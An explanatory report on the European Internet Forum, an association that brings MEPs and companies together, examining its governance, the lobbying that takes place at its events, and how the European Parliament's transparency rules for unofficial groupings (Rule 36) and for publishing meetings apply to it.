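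The bylaws allow the EIF to limit the number of companies with headquarters outside countries that are associated with the EU or endorse its values. Their share can never exceed a third of the membership, because a third of the votes could block changes to the statutes. So the EIF has guarded against foreign companies becoming too powerful, but it guarantees the candidates of companies in general a majority on the Board.

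### The EIF's defence

The EIF does not appear to have answered Corporate Europe Observatory directly, although other targets of the Observatory's criticism have. When the Business and Human Rights Centre invited a reply to two of the Observatory's articles, the trade association DigitalEurope (2026) said it was "incorrect" to describe the association as representing only or primarily Big Tech. The EIF's nearest equivalent is its general description of itself.

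The European Internet Forum has a serious case for its neutrality. It describes itself as "led and governed" by MEPs and says it takes no position and represents no specific interest. MEPs from different political groups decide its strategy, and one of them hosts each event and makes the final choice of speakers. The forum's members also disagree, so it is hard to see what single message it could promote on their behalf. *The Lobby Network* supports this last point. Publishers, hotels and online retailers wanted strict rules for the largest platforms, and even platforms such as Spotify hoped the rules would cover only their bigger rivals.

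It is fair to describe the EIF as "led" by MEPs, given the votes in the Steering Committee, but "governed" goes too far because a board without MEPs manages the association and approves its programme. The promise to take no position is easier to accept, since critics have produced no statement in which the EIF backed or opposed a law.

The European Internet Forum's purpose is less neutral than its policy on taking positions. Under its statutes, the forum seeks "to promote the development and use" of information and communication technologies. The bylaws add social inclusion, human rights and the competitiveness of European business. Most MEPs would support all of these aims, which leave room for strict regulation. But members must accept that digital technology should be promoted, which is a view on some of the questions Parliament has to decide, such as how far to restrict facial recognition.

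### Lobbying at a forum that takes no position

Although the forum has no common position, its members can still promote their own. Wolf Klinz and Mario David accepted in 2009 that MEP-industry forums host lobbying, but neither was speaking for the EIF. Klinz, who also sat on Parliament's economic committee, said of the financial services forum that "the interested parties of course defend their interests", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. David was talking about MEP-industry forums in general and saw nothing wrong with such lobbying as long as it was transparent.

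Their description also fits some of the EIF's events. The companies that spoke at the 2017 copyright debate were lobbying whether or not the EIF agreed with them. Its neutrality may have made the debate more useful to the companies, because an MEP can attend a forum's event without seeming to favour one firm.

Even so, the EIF's refusal to take positions does limit third-party lobbying. A company cannot present its demand to Parliament as the EIF's view, as Google could point to ECIPE's estimate of €85 billion. Consultants must also attend under the name of the member they represent. Elsewhere in Brussels, it can be much harder to tell who is speaking for whom. SOMO, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that one in five people who registered for the Commission's workshops on the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 had links to the companies that the law restrains. These registrants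 included people from 34 law firms and eight think tanks. By comparison, the EIF looks more like a venue for open lobbying than a front group.

David's defence depends on that openness, which is incomplete. Anyone can read the EIF's rules and see who sits on its Board, but the members who plan a debate discuss its subject and speakers on a members-only online forum. The EIF says that this ensures transparency. It does for members, but outsiders who see the final programme cannot tell which company suggested which speaker, or whom the lead MEP turned down.

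## Unofficial groupings: what Parliament's rules require

Which of Parliament's transparency rules for groups of MEPs apply to the EIF depends on what kind of group it is. An intergroup is a cross-party group on one subject that Parliament recognises and regulates, though it is not a body of Parliament. Parliament lists 28 for the current term, on subjects from cancer to wine. Unofficial groupings do similar work on other subjects, but Parliament neither recognises them nor records who belongs to them. A private association is a legal entity, so it can employ staff and hold money, and it may give MEPs seats in its governing bodies. The EIF is a private association, but its chair has also declared it to Parliament as an unofficial grouping.

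MEPs form intergroups at the start of each five-year term, and an application needs the signatures of at least three political groups, as the European Parliament's *What are intergroups and how are they formed?* explains. None of the current 28 intergroups covers digital policy, though the provisional list for the previous term included one on artificial intelligence and digital matters, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s political groups adopt a provisional list of intergroups*. A recognised intergroup could not replace the EIF in its current form, because only MEPs can be members. Companies can only support an intergroup and take part in its activities.

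### How the rules developed

Parliament has had rules for intergroups since 1999. In May 2008 it called for a public list of both registered and unregistered groups. When the journalist Nielsen asked for the list sixteen years later, officials replied that it did not exist yet (*Intergroups and unofficial groupings*, 2024).

The code of conduct that Parliament adopted in 2011 required individual MEPs to declare any seat on the board or committee of an association, and any money, staff or material support from third parties. Parliament's rules later required unofficial groupings to declare whatever support their MEPs had not declared individually. Parliament said in reply to a request by Teffer (2022), in *Friendship and intergroups declarations 2022*, that it had received no declarations from unofficial groupings since August 2021. It had earlier said the same of the period from December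 2019, so the groupings declared nothing for about three years. They had not necessarily broken the rule, because Parliament advised MEPs to include such support in their own declarations. But anyone who wanted to know who paid for a particular group had to search the declarations of about 700 MEPs.

Teffer made the request in December 2022, the month Belgian police arrested a vice-president of Parliament and several others over allegations that Qatar had paid for influence there. The affair, known as Qatargate, led Parliament to tighten its rules. MEPs approved the changes on 13 September 2023 by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2023). The changes took effect that November, but the detailed rules for a register of unofficial groupings applied only from 16 July 2024.

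### Rule 36

The reform gave unofficial groupings their own rule, first numbered 35a and now 36. The first of its eight paragraphs allows MEPs to form such groupings for informal exchanges across political groups and for contact with civil society (European Parliament, 2025). That paragraph does not specify a grouping's legal form.

Paragraph 2 requires groupings to be "fully transparent in their actions". They must avoid anything that people might confuse with Parliament's official work, and they may not use its name or logo. They may not hold events outside the EU that coincide with an official mission, and MEPs who take part must tell outsiders that they do so as individuals. The EIF's name complies with the rule on names. The European Internet Forum's *Celebrating a quarter century of digital dialogue* (2025) reports that its 25th anniversary reception took place in Parliament's Presidential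 Salon. That setting may have made the forum look official, but Rule 36 does not stop groupings from using Parliament's rooms.

Paragraph 3 lets political groups give unofficial groupings logistical help, except those that deal with a country for which Parliament has a standing delegation. Those groupings may not use Parliament's facilities at all. The exclusion was aimed at "friendship groups" with foreign states and has little bearing on the EIF.

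Under paragraph 4, a grouping must declare any support, in cash or in kind, by the end of the following month. If it doesn't, its chair has another 10 working days to make the declaration. If there is no chair, any MEP who takes part is responsible for making it.

Paragraph 5 lets lobbyists attend, support or co-host a grouping's activities on Parliament's premises only if they are in the Transparency Register. Parliament had already adopted a similar condition for lobbyists who take an active part in any event on its premises. That condition applied from July 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Active participation of lobbyists in internal European Parliament events*. The EIF requires all its member organisations to register, so paragraph 5 should cause it no difficulty. But the paragraph does not cover events elsewhere, such as the reception with GSMA in Barcelona.

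The last three paragraphs deal with enforcement. This is the job of the Quaestors, a handful of MEPs who handle administrative matters for their colleagues. They keep a public register of the declarations and can ban a grouping from Parliament's facilities for the rest of the term. In serious cases, Parliament's president can also penalise individual MEPs. Under the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure with a view to strengthening integrity* (2024), the penalties range from a reprimand to the loss of up to 60 days' allowance or a suspension of up to 60 days.

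Rule 35, on intergroups, has much the same wording in the version published by the European Parliament (2025). It differs mainly on declarations:

| | Intergroup (Rule 35) | Unofficial grouping (Rule 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for declaring support | Once a year | End of the following month |
| Support it must declare | Whatever MEPs would have to declare as individuals | Any support |
| Who must act if it declares nothing | Not specified | The chair, or any participating MEP if there is no chair |
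| Who appears in the public register | All intergroups | Only groupings that have declared support |

Unofficial groupings now have stricter duties on paper than intergroups, so the old complaint that they escape all rules is out of date. Enforcement is weak because Parliament does not collect information on these groupings and so has no list to check for those that have failed to declare.

Rule 36 was still in force in March 2026, when the latest grouping entered the register. Parliament's Bureau, made up chiefly of its president and vice-presidents, took two related decisions on 5 May 2025. One covers access to Parliament's buildings (European Parliament, 2025). The other, *Rules on conditionality and on the declaration and publication of meetings* (European Parliament, 2025), deals partly with meetings between Parliament's managers and lobbyists. Those managers are officials, not MEPs,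 so the decision adds nothing to what MEPs must publish.

### The EIF's entry in the register

The EIF is one of 18 groupings in the European Parliament's *Register of unofficial groupings declaring support received* for the current term. Kaljurand first declared it on 7 May 2025. The entry lists the EIF as the source of secretarial help with events and e-mails, and of money for the breakfasts and lunches the forum hosts in Parliament. It gives no amounts. The forum had been holding about 20 debates a year, so its staff had probably been supporting MEPs for some time before that declaration, which may have come late.

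It is unclear whether a Belgian association can itself be an unofficial grouping. A broad reading of Rule 36 would allow it, because paragraph 1 covers any cross-party group in which MEPs exchange views and meet outsiders. MEPs do both in the EIF, and its chair declared it as a grouping. The European Food Forum, a similar body for food and farming, is also in the register.

On a narrow reading, the association cannot be a grouping. The European Parliament says on its website that unofficial groupings "have no legal existence", whereas the EIF has existed in Belgian law since 2000. Rule 36 also concerns groups that MEPs form, and most of the EIF's members are organisations. The grouping would then consist only of the MEPs who take part, with the association as their outside supporter. The Transatlantic Policy Network's entry fits this reading. Del Castillo declared a "Transatlantic Policy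 Network European Parliament Group" that receives staff and events from the network itself, a US non-profit. (That title sits badly with the ban on using Parliament's name. The European Parliament Ceramics Forum now calls itself the European Policy Ceramics Forum.)

The register comes closest to an official answer, but it is not a ruling on the EIF's legal status, because officials take the details from MEPs' own declarations. The answer matters because of the membership fees. If the association is the grouping, "any support" should arguably include the €11,000 that each large company pays, and the register should name the companies. If the grouping is only the MEPs, naming the EIF is enough. Kaljurand's entry mixes the two readings, treating the EIF as both the grouping and its own supporter. As a result, the register is less informative about the EIF than about some smaller groups. For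 example, it shows that the Brewers of Europe supports the European Beer Group, and that the European Ceramic Industry Association gives the ceramics forum €5,000. To find out who ultimately pays for the EIF's breakfasts, readers have to look at the EIF's own website.

The code still requires MEPs to declare their own seats on the boards or committees of associations, paid or unpaid. On its plain wording, all ten MEPs on the EIF's Steering Committee should declare their seats. A very literal reading could extend this to all 56 MEPs in the forum, because the EIF's statutes make every member part of the Programming Committee, though that would be a strange result for MEPs who only attend an occasional breakfast. The register does not show whether the committee members have complied, because it covers support rather than seats.

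The EIF could do more to remind MEPs of Parliament's rules. In its transparency guidelines, it tells them to follow the code of conduct but uses the code's title from before the 2023 reform. The guidelines cover financial interests and travel, but do not mention Rule 36 or the newer duty to publish meetings.

### When a meeting is an event

Declarations of support show who pays for a forum, but not which lobbyists an MEP has met there. This was the main issue in a 2020 dispute over the European Food Forum. In *Lobbying watchdogs raise 'serious concern' over food policy group*, Wax (2020) reported for Politico that five MEPs had launched the forum in December 2019. Its members were 29 MEPs and 23 businesses, including Coca-Cola. Businesses paid up to €10,000 a year and civil society groups €500, much like the EIF's rates. The forum also said it took no position and that no member could sponsor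 its activities.

Vitor Teixeira of Transparency International objected that senior MEPs could use the forum to avoid publishing their contacts with lobbyists, "because it's not a meeting, it's an event". At the time, rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings with lobbyists on each report. The rules only encouraged other MEPs to do so.

Luisella Ciani, the food forum's director, replied that the forum was under "much more stringent rules" than intergroups because Belgian law required statutes, general assemblies, minutes and accounts. This is a reasonable answer on financial management. The EIF must appoint an auditor, and its statutes allow outsiders with an interest to ask for the decisions of its General Assembly. But association law mainly helps members check on the people who run their association. It does not require MEPs to disclose who attended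 a breakfast, which was Teixeira's point. Ciani also said that "all is published", but Wax noted that the forum's website did not show which companies paid what.

The dispute also showed why a varied list of speakers is weak evidence of balance. Irène Tolleret, a French MEP who co-founded the food forum, pointed to the industry critics it had invited and said "it's work, it's a forum for discussion". Henriette Christensen of the Pesticide Action Network, who had spoken at its debate on pesticides the week before, felt she was there only so that others could contradict her. The EIF also invites critics, but readers cannot tell from its programmes whether they get a serious hearing.

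The 2023 reform extended the duty to publish meetings to all MEPs. Under the new article in the European Parliament's code, they must publish every scheduled meeting with lobbyists that relates to parliamentary business, including those their assistants attend for them. The article makes exceptions for people's safety and other compelling reasons for confidentiality, but it does not specify whether a debate with many guests counts as a meeting.

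Kaljurand's record suggests that European Internet Forum (EIF) debates still go unpublished. On 15 April 2026 Kaljurand opened the forum's breakfast debate on the digital euro, inside Parliament. Parliament's records list 80 meetings that Kaljurand had published by June 2026, including one with Commission officials on the day of the breakfast. None names the EIF, although one entry from March names no organisation. Teixeira's objection therefore still applies, because an outsider cannot tell from these records which companies Kaljurand met through the forum.

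The same records list meetings with Microsoft, Cisco, Apple and GSMA, which suggests that Kaljurand does not hide contacts with industry. Many of the recorded meetings concern the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws on which Kaljurand is a rapporteur. The privacy group noyb had three meetings on the package, more than any named company, and the European consumer organisation BEUC and European Digital Rights had one each. So the chair of the EIF gives industry's critics plenty of access outside the forum.

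Another part of the reform narrows the gap for rapporteurs, who must now attach to their reports a list of everyone who gave them input on the subject. The text does not limit this to input from meetings, so if a company made a suggestion on the subject to Kaljurand at an EIF breakfast, the list should name it. Other MEPs on the committee can propose amendments without such a list.

### "MEP-led lobby groups"

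Criticism of the forums returned in June 2025, when Contexte's *In the "Fora" of the European Parliament* described informal groups of MEPs and industry as well established in Parliament. It named the internet forum alongside those for food and energy. Members defended the groups as simply places to exchange views, while NGOs questioned their governance and complained of lobbying that goes unnoticed.

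Two days later Schmoland published the article on the Kangaroo Group and SME Europe. The Kangaroo Group began in 1979 as an informal gathering of MEPs interested in the single market. Its members now include ExxonMobil and Philip Morris, and it receives up to €160,000 a year in fees and has its office inside Parliament. Its president is a sitting MEP, and it has held 39 registered lobby meetings with MEPs. SME Europe, which shares a logo with the EPP group, had four sitting MEPs in its governing structure and had held 10 such meetings.

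Schmoland found that only eight of the 31 MEPs involved had declared their role. The underlying table, Transparency International EU's *Kangaroo Group, SME Europe & SME Connect MEP members declarations of private interests* (2025), also covers SME Connect, a related body whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon. Some MEPs appear twice, so the table has 36 roles, of which MEPs had declared eight:

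| Organisation | MEPs' roles | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo Group | 10 | 2 |
| SME Connect | 17 | 1 |
| SME Europe | 9 | 5 |

This is good evidence that MEPs often leave such ties out of their declarations. It does not show that 23 MEPs broke the code, because the count includes ordinary members as well as those with executive roles, and the code clearly covers only boards, committees and "relevant" outside activities. Nine of the 31 also belong to the EIF, including Voss and Vaidere, who sit on its Steering Committee. The table does not cover the EIF, so it does not show whether the two declared those seats.

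The EIF meets two of Schmoland's four criteria for an "MEP-led lobby group" because it is a Belgian association and has been in the Transparency Register. It is less clear whether it meets a third, having held lobby meetings in its own name. Kaljurand's published meetings include no identifiable example, but other MEPs may have had such meetings.

The EIF does not meet the fourth criterion because MEPs cannot join its Governing Board. Schmoland is particularly concerned with MEPs whose roles carry legal obligations under Belgian law, and the EIF's bylaws place directors' liability on that board. The EIF's structure therefore avoids the specific conflict the article describes. A critic could fairly say that the MEPs on the Steering Committee help to lead the organisation, but including them would mean widening Schmoland's definition.

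Schmoland's proposals would still affect the EIF if Parliament applied them to every registered organisation that seeks to influence EU policy. The most far-reaching proposal would ban MEPs from any involvement with such organisations, paid or unpaid. The EIF would struggle to claim an exemption because its statutes commit it to contributing to "the development of appropriate public policies". Without MEPs, it would have to dissolve. Schmoland also wants Parliament to stop paid events on its premises and to remove lobby groups' registered offices from its buildings. The Kangaroo Group charges for its lunch debates, but the EIF relies on annual fees, so Parliament would have to decide whether a breakfast mainly for paying members is a paid event.

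If there is no ban, Schmoland wants MEPs to declare their affiliations and withdraw from any work related to the groups concerned. Declaring a seat on the Steering Committee would be easy for the EIF's MEPs, but withdrawing from related work would be much harder because the forum covers nearly all of digital policy. Kaljurand might have to choose between chairing the EIF and being a rapporteur on the Digital Omnibus.
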